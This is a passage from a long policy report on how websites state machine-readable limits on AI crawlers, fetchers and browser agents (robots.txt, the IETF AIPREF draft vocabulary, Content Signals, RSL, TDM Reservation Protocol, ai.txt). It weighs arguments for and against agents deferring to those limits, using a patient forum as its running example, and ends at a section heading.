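# Should AI agents honor a website's machine-readable limits on purpose?

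## How websites tell automated visitors what they may do

A website's owner can tell automated programs which pages they may fetch by placing a plain text file called robots.txt at the root of the site (for example, example.com/robots.txt). Most of these programs are crawlers, which follow links from page to page and download what they find. Search engines have long used crawlers to build their indexes. AI companies now use them too, to gather text for training models and to find pages that a chatbot can draw on in an answer. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites analyses by the network companies Akamai and Imperva in which automated crawlers account for roughly 50–70% of website traffic.

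Many site owners want some automated visitors and not others. An owner may welcome a search engine, which sends readers, but refuse a company that wants the same pages as training data. Purpose-limited permission allows some uses of content and not others. In this report, a signal is a machine-readable statement of what automated visitors may fetch or do with a site's content. The robots.txt file is the oldest signal in wide use, and its design still shapes newer ones.

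The robots.txt file dates from 1994, when crawlers were overwhelming the site of a webmaster named Martijn Koster. Illyes recounts in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* that Koster created the file, other webmasters contributed to it, and search engines adopted it to help site owners manage the load on their servers. It served as an informal standard for over twenty years. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, written by Koster, Illyes and colleagues.

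### How a crawler reads the file

The file consists of groups. Each group opens with one or more "User-agent" lines, which give the names of crawlers, and continues with rules that allow or disallow paths, a path being the part of a web address that follows the site's name. A short file for an imaginary site might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
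Allow: /members/welcome
```

Suppose GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, is about to fetch the page at /news/today. It first downloads robots.txt and looks for a group under its own name, ignoring case. It finds one, whose only rule disallows "/". Every path on the site begins with a slash, so the rule covers the whole site, and a compliant GPTBot fetches nothing there except robots.txt. The second group doesn't apply to GPTBot, because the asterisk stands for every crawler that has no group of its own.

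A crawler named ExampleBot would follow the asterisk group. It may fetch /news/today because no rule in that group matches that path. The path /members/list matches the Disallow line, so ExampleBot does not fetch it. The path /members/welcome matches both lines. In that case the longer rule applies, and the Allow line has sixteen characters to the Disallow line's nine, so ExampleBot may fetch the page. If the two rules were the same length, the Allow line would apply. If the owner later adds a group for ExampleBot with a single rule about /drafts/, ExampleBot stops reading the asterisk group, and the restriction on /members/ no longer applies to it.

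RFC 9309 also specifies what a crawler should do when it cannot get the file. If the server reports that the file does not exist, the crawler may fetch anything on the site, so under the protocol an owner who has expressed no wish has allowed everything. If the server fails instead, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits, at least until the fault has lasted a long time (the document gives 30 days as an example). Crawlers may keep a copy of the file but should not normally rely on it for more than 24 hours, so an owner's changes may not take effect for a day.

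Nothing in the robots.txt protocol forces a crawler to comply. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". They also warn that listing a path in robots.txt reveals it to anyone who reads the file, so an owner who wants to keep a page private needs a password or a similar barrier. A crawler that ignores the file can usually still get the page, but most large AI companies' crawlers followed the file's rules on the sites where Liu and colleagues tested them.

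### Four kinds of automated visitor

AI companies send programs to websites to do several different jobs, and the operator (the company or person that runs the program) often gives each job a separate name.

A training crawler collects pages in bulk to train AI models. OpenAI runs one called GPTBot and, according to its public overview of its crawlers, treats a rule against GPTBot as a request to keep the site's content out of the training of its generative models. Some AI companies instead rely on pages collected by others, such as Common Crawl, whose crawler is called CCBot.

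A search crawler collects pages for an index that people or chatbots later search. OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, supplies the search features in ChatGPT. OpenAI treats the settings for its two crawlers as independent, so a site owner can allow OAI-SearchBot and block GPTBot.

A user-triggered fetcher runs on its operator's servers and fetches a page in response to a user's request. For example, when someone asks ChatGPT a question that its training data cannot answer, a program named ChatGPT-User may visit a web page to get the missing information. Companies disagree about whether robots.txt binds such a program. OpenAI says that because a user started the action, "robots.txt rules may not apply". In December 2025, it removed wording that had committed ChatGPT-User to following the file, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy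 changes*. Anthropic lets sites block its equivalent fetcher, Claude-User, through robots.txt.

A browser agent is an AI system that reads, clicks and types in a web browser to carry out a user's task. One example is the browser that Anthropic hosts for its model Claude, which the company lists as Claude-Agent and documents separately from its crawlers and fetchers. Like a user-triggered fetcher, this browser runs on Anthropic's machines, but a browser agent can fill in forms and press buttons as well as retrieve pages. Some browser agents work inside the user's own browser. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) points out that this gives them access to the passwords, email and financial accounts stored there.

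Browser agents are also the hardest of these visitors to recognize, because they use real browsers to do things that people ordinarily do. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared detection methods and found that the bot detection of Cloudflare, which many sites pay to filter their traffic, caught only one of seven agents. Robots.txt is of little use to an owner who is willing to let these agents in. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a travel assistant that may check whether seats are available but should not pay for a booking without a person's approval. An owner can't express that rule in robots.txt, which can only allow or disallow paths.

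### Permission to fetch and permission to use

A robots.txt rule covers whether a given program may fetch a given path, but the dispute over AI is mostly about how an operator uses a page once it has a copy. A single copy can go into a search index, a training set and a chatbot's answer. OpenAI tells site owners who allow both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot that it may crawl the site once and use the result for both training and search.

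A site owner can refuse a use of the site's content without stopping crawlers from fetching it. Google, for example, offers owners the name Google-Extended, which does not belong to any crawler. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a control token that owners can disallow to restrict some of the ways Google's generative models may use their content, without changing how Googlebot, the company's search crawler, fetches the site.

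Website owners can also check access more easily than use. A fetch that breaks the rules shows up in the server's logs if the visitor gives its real name, but a forbidden use happens on somebody else's computers. Companies say they do not train directly on pages fetched for search or to answer a user's question, but Liu and colleagues observe that owners can neither verify nor enforce this for search crawlers. Pages fetched by an assistant may also enter training indirectly if the company trains on its users' conversations.

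Robots.txt rules could specify only crawler names and paths, so AI companies and site owners used the names to indicate purposes. If a company uses one crawler for training and another for search, a rule about either crawler is in effect a rule about its purpose. In a position paper for a standards workshop, OpenAI said it had pioneered this use of the file and that other developers had widely adopted it. It also called the method incomplete, because many creators do not control the websites where their work appears. Lack of awareness is also a problem, since 59% of the 203 professional artists whom Liu and colleagues surveyed had never heard of robots.txt.

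Controlling crawlers by name is a crude method, even for a site owner who knows it well. It works only if every company uses a separate name for each purpose and every site knows all the names. Liu and colleagues worked from a list of 24 AI-related names. *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, a guide for site owners from specification.website, offers a sample file for the common case of allowing search but refusing training, and the file has to list eleven names individually. It omits Bytespider, ByteDance's crawler, which the guide describes as widely used for training. Because the file's last group allows every crawler not named earlier, it allows Bytespider and will also allow any new crawler a company launches. The owner could change the last group to refuse unnamed crawlers, but that would also turn away every search engine the file doesn't name.

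The names that site owners can block also don't correspond neatly to the purposes owners have in mind. According to specification.website, disallowing Google-Extended doesn't keep a site out of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results. Those summaries count as part of Search, and the control for them is in a different tool. A site that blocks OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot disappears from ChatGPT's search answers but can still appear there as a plain link. An owner who wants links without AI-written answers might therefore come closer to that by blocking the search crawler, even though its name suggests otherwise.

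Perhaps for such reasons, few startups distinguish between training and search crawlers. Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt rules of 569 startup websites on October 7, 2026, and found that 467 had no rules specifically for any AI crawler. Only 15 blocked at least one training crawler while allowing the three main AI search crawlers. Startups need people to find them, while news publishers have more to lose, so the results for publishers would look different.

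*Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on October 30, 2026, the four companies backed a single name that a website owner can put in robots.txt to refuse generative AI training by all of them. No crawler uses that name. The entry expresses a wish about use and, as TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* explains, does not control whether a bot can fetch the page. The draft behind it defines a preference about training, but Rijo reports that Google will also use the entry to keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages. An owner who wants to refuse AI-written answers from every company still needs other controls.

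### A patient forum and four visitors

Suppose people with a chronic illness compare treatments and side effects on a public forum that anyone can read without an account. The forum's operators, not the patients who wrote the posts, publish a signal that allows search but disallows AI training and AI-written answers. These preferences fit the three categories (Search, AI Training and AI Use) in the draft vocabulary of AIPREF, the IETF working group on AI usage preferences.

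A training crawler copies every thread on a patient forum into a dataset for a future model. A search crawler copies the same threads into an index, which will be used to show links to people who search for a symptom or a drug. Then an AI assistant visits because its user has asked whether a certain medicine causes hair loss. The user didn't mention a website, so the assistant has chosen a thread on the forum itself and will base its answer on what patients reported there.

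The last visitor is a browser agent. Its user found the thread, gave the agent the address and asked for a summary of what people say about the medicine. The agent opens the page in a browser, much as the user would. It will produce nearly the same text as the assistant, from the same posts, but here a person chose the page. The draft standard does not settle whether that matters. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) excludes material that the user "directly" provides from the AI Use category, but lists as an open issue whether giving a web address counts.

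Should these visitors follow the forum's limits, and how should an agent interpret those limits when its own purpose is mixed or unclear? One view is that the agent should defer to the site, because whoever publishes the content may decide how machines may use it. Another is that an agent working for a person is that person's tool, and may read and summarize whatever the person could without it. A third, which draws on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, is that the agent should ask whether its use of the posts fits the norms of the setting where the patients shared them.

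## The formats in which sites state permitted purposes

The patient forum's owners can express all three of their preferences in one line:

```
train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y
```

The line disallows AI training and AI-written answers and allows search. It follows draft 08 of the AIPREF vocabulary, which Keller and Thomson published in September 2026. Because it names purposes rather than crawlers, it also applies to crawlers the forum's owners have never heard of. A company that collects pages for several purposes could fetch each page once and limit each use to what the site prefers. Martin Thomson, one of the draft's two editors, gives both points as reasons for a common vocabulary on his blog, Low Entropy.

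The vocabulary is unfinished, and Keller and Thomson warn at the top of draft 08 that the working group has not reached consensus on any of the text. The editors have rewritten the categories several times since 2025, which has changed the answer for two of the forum's four visitors, the assistant and the browser agent.

### Three categories and three values

An operator that reads a statement of preference classes each category of use as allowed, disallowed or unknown. Whoever states the preference can only allow or disallow a category, and a category they express no preference about is unknown. Keller and Thomson take no position on how an operator should treat an unknown preference, so an operator can take it as permission or as refusal and still conform to their draft. Under robots.txt, by contrast, a missing file leaves a crawler free to fetch anything.

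AI Training means "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". An asset is any digital file or stream of data, and learned parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. A model is generative if someone uses it, or offers it for use, to produce synthetic text, images or other media. Models that only classify, rank or score things don't count, even if they write out reasons for their scores. The forum's refusal of AI Training would therefore not cover a company training a spam filter on its posts.

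AI Use means giving an asset to a generative model as input, unless the user provided the asset directly. The typical case is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds pages relevant to a question and passes their text to the model to use in its answer.

The Search category covers applications whose main purpose is to select assets and direct users to them. A result must link to the place where the search engine got the asset, and any excerpt must help people judge whether the result is relevant. Titles, excerpts and their translations fall under Search, but summaries don't, even when a link accompanies them.

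Search also overrides the other two categories. Search engines train models on the pages they index and use those models to rank results, so without this rule, an owner who refused training but allowed search would be giving contradictory instructions. Under the draft, an owner who allows search also allows this internal training, as long as the resulting models and their outputs are used only in the search application. The forum's line therefore permits a search engine to train even a generative model on patients' posts, if the company never uses that model in a chatbot. This would probably surprise some owners who write "train-ai=n".

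The draft is less clear about an owner who writes only "train-ai=n". The search engine's training then falls under Search, for which the preference is unknown, and Keller and Thomson do not say whether an unknown preference can override a refusal.

A page can carry conflicting preferences in robots.txt, in the HTTP headers (information the server sends along with the page) and inside the file itself. A separate rule resolves these conflicts one category at a time. If any statement disallows a use, the use is disallowed. If none disallows it and at least one allows it, the use is allowed. Otherwise the preference is unknown. So if the forum's robots.txt allows search but the header for one thread disallows it, a compliant search engine leaves that thread out. Disallowing AI Training in the header does not affect permission for Search in robots.txt. A contract, such as a license the forum has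 sold to one AI company, can override all of these statements.

When statements conflict, the most restrictive one applies no matter who made it, and the draft provides no general way to establish who made it. Keller and Thomson note that a preference in robots.txt implies only that it came from a server. An operator can't tell from the patient forum's file whether the patients who wrote the posts agree with the preference.

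### Parsing the line

The draft borrows its format from an existing HTTP standard, in which a line consists of keys and values separated by commas. Software looks for the label of each of the three categories. If the value is a bare "y", that use is allowed, and if it is a bare "n", the use is disallowed. Anything else, including a missing label, leaves the preference unknown. Keller and Thomson give this example:

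```
train-ai=y, search=n
```

AI Training is allowed, Search is disallowed, and AI Use is unknown because the label "ai-use" does not appear. A developer may train a chatbot on the page, a search engine should not list it, and the owner has stated no preference on AI-written answers. Most owners want nearly the opposite. According to Thomson, the most common request is for a way to appear in search and refuse everything else.

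The draft's other main example shows how a line can cancel itself:

```
train-ai=y, train-ai, search=n, search="n"
```

Both labels appear twice, and the format keeps only the last value for each. The second "train-ai" has no value, which the format treats as the logical value "true". The second "search" has its "n" in quotation marks, which makes it a string. Neither is a bare "y" or "n", so under the draft both preferences are unknown. AI Use is also unknown because its label is missing. The software reports no error, although a person who saw the line would guess that the owner objects to search.

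Smaller errors can also make a preference unknown. If an owner writes "Train-AI=n", the capital letters make the whole line unreadable, so every preference in it becomes unknown, including those typed correctly. Writing "train-ai=no" also produces an unknown preference. The line "train-ai=n, train-ai=y" allows training because the last value counts, but the same two preferences in separate statements disallow it.

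These rules make the line predictable for software, but failures give no warning and always result in "unknown". Since operators may treat "unknown" as they like, a typing error can turn a refusal into permission.

### The four visitors under draft 08

If the training crawler's operator is building a generative model, the site's preference disallows training on the threads. This preference covers only how the threads are used, while path rules in robots.txt govern whether they may be fetched. Participants confirmed that separation, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). Copying the threads therefore doesn't violate the preference, but the operator then has to keep the preference with the copy and exclude the copy from training. Draft 08 also contains an unresolved proposal (issue 245) that developers who distribute a model should pass on the preferences attached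 to its training data.

A company could say that it is training a classifier, which the forum's refusal does not cover. Some participants in April worried about a "bait-and-switch", in which a company trains a model for a non-generative purpose and later uses it to generate text. Draft 08 exempts only models used exclusively for non-generative tasks, so the model would then lose its exemption, but the posts would already have shaped its parameters.

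The search crawler may index every thread, and the search engine may show links with short excerpts. If the same company puts an AI-written summary of the threads above those links, the summary falls under AI Use, which the forum has refused.

The forum's refusal of AI Use also applies to the assistant that searched for reports of hair loss. Its user asked a question but supplied no page, and the assistant fed the thread to a generative model to write an answer. Linking to the thread would not make the answer search. If the assistant had instead returned a list of relevant threads with an excerpt from each, it could have claimed to be a search application, and the forum allows search.

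The browser agent's case is undecided because the group has not settled whether a user who gives an address has provided the content directly (issue 249). If giving an address counts, the agent's summary falls outside AI Use. The summary isn't training or search either, so no category covers it and the forum has expressed no preference about it. If giving an address doesn't count, the summary is AI Use, which the forum has refused.

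EDRLab, a European laboratory for digital reading technology, explains that material users supply themselves might be exempt because a person who gives a document to a translation service such as DeepL is arguably in control and responsible for the content, whereas a RAG system fetches news from the web without the user's knowledge. EDRLab adds that software makers need not make this exemption, since Adobe's image generator Firefly checks the preferences attached even to user-supplied material. Adobe has a reason for caution that the maker of a general assistant may lack, because it sells Firefly to professionals as commercially safe.

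The objection is that an address is an easy way around a site's controls. The April minutes record a concern that users could bypass robots.txt by pasting addresses into a model. An operator could also design an assistant to qualify for the exemption, for example by having it show the user three links, ask which one to read and treat the click as the user's own choice of page. But refusing to count addresses would also be odd. A user who pastes the thread's text into a chat window has plainly provided it directly, and the model receives the same words if the user pastes the address instead.

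Browser agents rarely stop at one page. If the agent follows a link from the forum thread to a second thread, the user has provided neither the second thread's text nor its address. On the natural reading of draft 08, the second thread falls under AI Use however the group resolves issue 249. An agent could then be free to summarize the first thread but not the second.

The working group debated the question on its mailing list from August 31 to September 2, 2026, in a thread titled "What counts as 'directly provided by the user'?" The issue was still open when draft 08 of the vocabulary, which remains the latest version, appeared on September 14. In October, a participant asked why the group was protecting "non-consensual" use by AI users, according to the list's index (IETF, 2026). In early November, the chairs circulated a draft agenda for the group's session at IETF 127 in San Francisco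 and a poll about a further meeting in February 2027.

### How the categories changed

The IETF set up the working group in January 2025 and expected it to finish two specifications by that August, according to the group history in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* (2026). One was to define the vocabulary, and the other how sites attach preferences to content. The group later moved both deadlines to August 2026, and the vocabulary specification has missed that date too.

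| Version | Date | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 02 | July 2025 | Automated Processing, AI Training, Generative AI Training, AI Use, Search |
| Draft 03 | September 2025 | Automated Processing, AI Training, Generative AI Training, Search |
| Zürich proposal | October 2025 | Foundation Model Production, AI Output, Search |
| Draft 05 | December 2025 | Foundation Model Production, Search |
| Drafts 06 and 07 | April and August 2026 | AI Model Training, Search |
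| Draft 08 | September 2026 | AI Training, AI Use, Search |

The AI Use category, which in draft 02 covered any use of an asset as input to a trained model, was disputed from the start. Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) gives an insider's account, since Paul Keller, the draft's other editor, works for that organization. Opponents thought the category was so broad that site owners could use it to control almost any software-assisted reading of a public page, including by people who depend on accessibility tools. They were not reassured that preferences were voluntary, because lawmakers might later require companies to follow them. Supporters replied that publishers wanted control over exactly these uses and expected to build businesses on them. On August 8, 2025, the chairs told the editors to remove AI Use because they saw no path to agreement.

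Open Future thought the removal made sense for now but considered the legal fear overstated. Opponents had cited the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models as a warning, but the code refers to robots.txt only in connection with training. Open Future thought this showed that regulators can limit such references to particular uses.

The text failed even after the removal. In September 2025 the chairs issued a last call, the step at which a working group decides whether a document is ready, and several participants objected to the whole approach. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) summarizes their objection as AI being "a technique, not a purpose". On this view, refusing "AI" is like refusing the Python programming language. The site's owner cares about the product, whether that is a model that competes with the site or a summary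 that saves readers a visit.

At a meeting in Zürich a few weeks later, the group tried to define categories by what a system outputs, regardless of what happens inside it. Draft 03 had assumed that an operator could separate training a model from using it. According to Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2025), representatives of a search engine said that ordinary search currently requires training on the pages in the index, so an owner who allowed search but refused training might not get useful search listings. Under the Zürich proposal, AI Output covered any use of an asset to generate what an AI-based system presents to its clients. Search was the narrower case in which the output contained a link and only word-for-word excerpts. Participants disagreed so much about the name "search" that they used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder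 during the discussion.

Output is easier to observe than internal processing, but the two are hard to separate. Thomson asks how a chatbot could keep them separate, and calls this perhaps the most important question for the proposal to resolve. Suppose the forum refuses AI Output, and one model reads the threads for internal purposes only and concludes that many patients reported hair loss. It passes that conclusion to a second model, which writes the answer. The threads have influenced the output even though the second model did not process them.

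Browser agents exposed another weakness. A preference about what a system presents to people can be applied only if the system can tell when a person is looking. At the group's November 2025 meeting, Thomson asked how a system could tell that a human was on the other end, according to the IETF's minutes. An agent may read a search result, pass part of it to another agent and show its user only the final booking or summary. Participants also found it confusing that Search sat inside AI Output, since most owners want to permit Search and refuse AI Output.

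By December only two categories were left. The chairs told the wider IETF in March 2026 that they had removed many of the contentious terms and were aiming for a minimum viable product (IETF minutes, 2026). Keller and Thomson's draft 07 still had only two categories in August. Under that draft, the patient forum could have refused training and allowed search, but it could not have refused AI-written answers. It could have neither allowed nor disallowed the assistant and the browser agent, because no category described what they do.

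Publishers had already argued for restoring the AI Use category. At the April meeting, participants said that crawling for RAG was replacing search traffic and sharply cutting the number of readers search engines sent to small publishers. They also said that invented or misattributed answers, such as "Frankenstein recipes" assembled from several sources, damaged their reputations. One participant objected that controlling how people use information after it is published conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. The group asked several members to draft a proposal, and the category returned in draft 08.

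The new version is narrower than the one the chairs removed in 2025. It covers only generative models and exempts assets that users provide directly. The exemption partly answers the complaint that sites would gain control over people's own tools, but it also led to issue 249. The definition also seems open to the objection that defeated draft 03. Keller and Thomson write that their categories describe "concrete, observable outcomes" and avoid the internal details of systems. Search fits that description, because anyone can check whether a result has a link. But AI Use depends on whether an operator fed a page to a generative model, a matter of technique that the site usually can't see.

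The table also shows that the vocabulary no longer includes its broadest category, Automated Processing. Supporters of the category wanted a way to refuse unforeseen uses, while opponents feared unintended consequences. Thomson observes that AI was an unforeseen use of the web. Without a general category, the forum's owners can refuse only uses the vocabulary already describes, and a new use will start with no preference attached.

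### Formats already in use

Site owners who want to state purposes today can choose among several other formats. Cloudflare's Content Signals, introduced in September 2025, are the closest to draft 08. An owner adds a line to robots.txt, and the forum's would be:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no
```

Open Future noted that the three categories proposed in Zürich broadly mirrored Cloudflare's, and took this as evidence that owners care about these uses. In Cloudflare's format, as in AIPREF, leaving out a signal neither grants nor refuses permission. For the forum, the main difference is that a refusal in Cloudflare's format appears to cover the browser agent's summary, because "ai-input" covers putting content into AI models and has no stated exception for pages that a user supplies. The two formats are also incompatible as text. A program written for draft 08 would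 not recognize the label "ai-train", and it would treat "search=yes" as unknown because the value is not a bare "y".

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) can express much more. A publisher describes its terms in a structured license file and links to it from robots.txt. The license can permit or prohibit search, AI training and the use of content as AI input, and it can set a price, for example for each crawl or each use in an AI answer. The forum could allow search for free but charge companies to use its threads in AI answers. In April a participant told the AIPREF group that the "AI input" categories in both RSL and Content Signals were designed to be compatible with AIPREF. That compatibility concerns what the categories mean, so an agent that understands only AIPREF's three labels would still miss the price.

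The TDM Reservation Protocol is older and less specific. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium designed it around a provision of EU copyright law that lets rights holders reserve text and data mining, the automated analysis of content to find patterns and other information. An owner sets a value to 1 to reserve those rights or 0 to leave them unreserved, and can link to a policy with licensing terms. The setting can go in a dedicated file, an HTTP header or a page's metadata. It resembles the broad Automated Processing category that AIPREF dropped. If the forum reserved its rights this way, the setting alone would not distinguish AI training from AI-written answers. A visitor would have to look for that distinction in the linked policy, if the forum had written one.

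The company Spawning introduced ai.txt in 2023 for artists and other owners of media. Developers are meant to check it when they download the files for a dataset. If the dataset is a list of web addresses that somebody else collected earlier, the developer then sees the owner's current wishes rather than those in force when the addresses were collected. The format sorts permissions by type of content, such as text, images, audio or code, so an illustrator could refuse the use of images while leaving text available. The patient forum would gain little from this because its threads are all text, and ai.txt has no separate setting for answers written at a user's request.

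These formats, like robots.txt rules, cannot specify which actions a browser agent may take on a page. Marro and colleagues propose a separate file, agent-permissions.json, to do this.

The best-known adoption figures come from the formats' own backers, and they measure different things. When Cloudflare announced Content Signals, it said that more than 3.8 million domains used its service for managing robots.txt and that it would add the new signals to their files. By default, the added line allowed search, refused training and stated no preference on AI input. RSL's backers said in December 2025 that more than 1,500 media organizations, brands and technology companies supported the standard, but an organization can endorse a standard without publishing a license. Researchers who read only robots.txt will miss preferences stated through the TDM Reservation Protocol or ai.txt, which are published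 elsewhere.

Cloudflare's figure is by far the larger, but it is harder to interpret as a count of owners' wishes. Owners had chosen a service that told AI companies not to train on their content, so they probably did want to refuse training. Their silence on AI input may reflect only Cloudflare's default. At the November 2025 meeting, one of AIPREF's chairs asked how many people ever change such defaults. Another participant, who runs a small site, said that someone else expressed preferences on the site's behalf and that it was hard to keep track of what they did.

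## The case for deferring to the site

The AIPREF vocabulary helps an operator understand a site's wishes but gives no reason to follow them. According to the IETF's minutes, text discussed in April 2026 described the standard's main purpose as ensuring that recipients understand preferences, and did not require compliance. Anyone who thinks an assistant should honor the patient forum's refusal of AI-written answers needs another argument for it.

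Publishers in the AIPREF debate and researchers who design rules for web agents have offered four arguments for following a site's stated limits by default. On their view, an agent should depart from those limits only for a reason that outweighs the site's wishes, and convenience is not enough. The arguments rest on different premises, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

### Consent to one use is not consent to another

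Search brings a site readers, while an AI answer may keep them away, so the site's owner can sensibly accept one and refuse the other. Permission for one use therefore doesn't extend to another with different consequences. If the owner has refused the second use in a form the agent can read, the agent can't claim to have misunderstood. The forum welcomes search engines, but that doesn't give the assistant permission to summarize its threads.

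Open Future reports that staying in ordinary search while opting out of AI training had been a key requirement of rights holders since its first discussions about implementing EU copyright law. Owners can already do this with many training crawlers by blocking them by name, so an end-user representative who follows the AIPREF meetings exaggerates in *What I'm Tracking at the IETF This Week* by writing that "you either give everything away or disappear from the internet." But where one crawler serves several purposes, an owner may let it in only to remain findable, and that doesn't mean the owner agrees to everything else its operator does.

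The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that anyone needs the site's consent. People don't ask a newspaper for permission before telling a friend what an article said. A defender can argue instead that a clear request from the people who run a site is a reason to do as they ask, even if they have no right to insist. This more modest premise still supports deferring to the site by default, though the default is weaker.

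### An exchange of content for visitors

In 1992 the web's designers reserved an error code, 402 ("Payment Required"), for small payments for content. Marro and colleagues recount that it never caught on because advertising and subscriptions became the main ways to earn money online. Both depend on people visiting sites. A search engine that copies a page and sends readers to it maintains this exchange of content for visits. AI scrapers threaten the exchange, they write, by consuming content without viewing ads or generating subscriptions. The argument for deferring to the site also assumes that, in fairness, whoever benefits from an exchange should either do their part or respect the other side's refusal to continue. An assistant that gives users the substance of a page without sending them there should therefore leave out sites that have refused this use.

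Some publishers object more to the terms of the exchange than to AI itself. At the April meeting, one participant suggested preferences that would let publishers opt in to generative features only if guaranteed proper attribution and links. But a link restores the exchange only if people click on it.

The patient forum may carry no advertising, but it still needs visitors, because some of them join and write the next posts. Someone who learns from an assistant that the medicine can cause hair loss may never post about their own experience. The argument is much weaker for a public health agency that wants its advice to reach people by any route. Anyone who makes the argument must also explain why blocking ads does not do comparable harm. The best reply is that a site can survive some readers who give nothing back, but perhaps not a product that makes most visits unnecessary. The strength of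 that reply depends on how many visits AI answers replace.

### Letting sites block only the agents that ignore them

Many site owners can't tell a helpful agent from a harmful one, so they put obstacles in front of anything that looks automated. Marro and colleagues list error pages, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to check that a visitor is human) and strict limits on request rates. These measures also shut out accessibility tools and other software that owners might welcome. If enough agents reliably followed stated rules, owners could admit those agents and focus on blocking the rest. Developers of useful agents would then have a self-interested reason to comply, whatever they thought of the site's rights.

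Publishers already restrict access as an alternative to stating preferences. A workshop report published by the IETF lists paywalls and selective blocking, along with robots.txt and terms of service, among the ways publishers express their wishes about AI training.

But what is good for agent developers as a group may not be good for each of them, since a developer gains most when everyone else complies and its own agent does not. Marro and colleagues accept that a file of permissions cannot align incentives by itself, and they only "suspect" that many agents would comply if they had the chance. Sites would also need to recognize the agents that deserve admission, which is difficult when Cloudflare's detection caught only one of the seven browser agents in *FP-Agent*. Marro and colleagues also concede that sites funded by human attention may not want the bargain, since even an obedient agent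 doesn't look at ads. The argument from coordination therefore offers the least to these sites, although the argument from exchange is strongest for them.

AI companies have begun to coordinate on how websites can opt out of training. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes its support for the shared robots.txt entry of October 30, 2026, as a "voluntary effort" and encourages other providers to join. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* builds the entry from ordinary robots.txt groups with no new grammar, so many existing crawlers could read it with little change. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, where people submit more than a thousand such individual drafts a year. Still, Cooper (2026) expects in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that it could become the usual way to refuse training, because the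 four largest search and AI providers have committed to supporting it by 2027.

The same companies did not agree on a matching entry for search. Cooper thinks a simple way to write "search: yes; AI training: no" could have been powerful, because two of the four companies account for almost the entire web search market. The agreement also does little to address the patient forum's objection to being summarized.

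### A higher standard at scale

An AI company decides once how its assistant will treat a site's limits, and the assistant then repeats that decision for every user on every site. Marro and colleagues note that even beneficial tools "can overwhelm websites or violate usage policies when deployed at scale". The company should therefore judge its policy by the total effect. A person who reads a thread and tells a friend about it does the forum no measurable harm, but the same conduct may be wrong as a policy. This applies even to the browser agent, whose single visit to the forum looks much like the user's own.

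Scale multiplies benefits too, and agents' effects should be compared with what users would have done without them. If ten thousand people would have opened the thread anyway, ten thousand agent visits add little to the load on the server. Where agents add load, slowing them down would solve the problem without limiting what they visit for. The argument from scale supports purpose limits only to the extent that agents replace human visits or spread the same mistake to many users, such as listing a side effect that no patient reported.

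### The dispute over "non-consensual" use

All four arguments become harder to apply when a person has asked for the page. Draft 08 exempts material that the user supplies, and Nate Hake has raised two questions about that exemption on the AIPREF mailing list. He started the August thread on what counts as "directly provided by the user". On October 21, 2026, he used the subject line of another message to ask why the group was protecting "non-consensual" AI use on a user's behalf, and he requested examples.

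Hake's wording treats a use as non-consensual even though a user requested it. On this view, the use needs the site's consent, which a user cannot give.

Others in the debate start from the user's needs. Farzaneh Badii, a participant in the working group, has argued this side in several places. *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, in the newsletter Digital Medusa, warns that owners who opt out under a broad definition may block "the summaries, translations, AI assistants that end users depend on". In 2025, the editors added text to the vocabulary, reproduced by Open Future, that describes people with accessibility needs who ignore a refusal so that they can get automated captions or a format they can use. On November 3, two weeks after Hake asked for examples, Badii opened a thread called "Use cases for accessibility".

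Accessibility is a strong justification for ignoring a site's refusal, but it applies only when a person could not otherwise use the page. The user who asked about hair loss could have read the thread directly, so that user's assistant needs the broader defense that people may read public pages with whatever software they choose, whether or not the site consents.

### When the site is not the author

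The forum's operators wrote the refusal, and their interests can differ from those of the patients who wrote the posts. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, notes that platforms license their users' content to AI companies or use it to train their own models. The forum could publish "train-ai=n" and then sell the threads to a developer, in which case the refusal would protect the forum's price but not the patients' privacy.

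Two participants at a June 2025 meeting of the working group stressed that preference signals confer no rights and that the vocabulary does not presume the people using it are rights holders, according to the IETF's minutes (2025). Digital Medusa reports "quite a lot of debate" even about what to call the people who state preferences.

Defenders of deference can reply that most of their case doesn't depend on who wrote the posts. The forum still pays for the servers and loses the visitors, and it can still offer to admit agents that follow its rules. The argument from consent is weaker, because the signal, though good evidence of what the operators want, is weak evidence of what the patients want.

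There is still a reason to give a platform's refusal more weight than its permission. An author loses some readers when an agent honors a refusal the author doesn't share, but a company that trains a model on posts against the author's wishes cannot easily remove the posts' influence from the model. This argument is stronger for training than for a single answer. It also implies that a forum's "train-ai=y" should not by itself decide whether companies train on its patients' posts. Patients typing into a forum's text box cannot attach a refusal of their own, whereas an illustrator can embed one in an image file, and under AIPREF's rule for conflicts that refusal prevails over the site's permission.

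### Refusals by default

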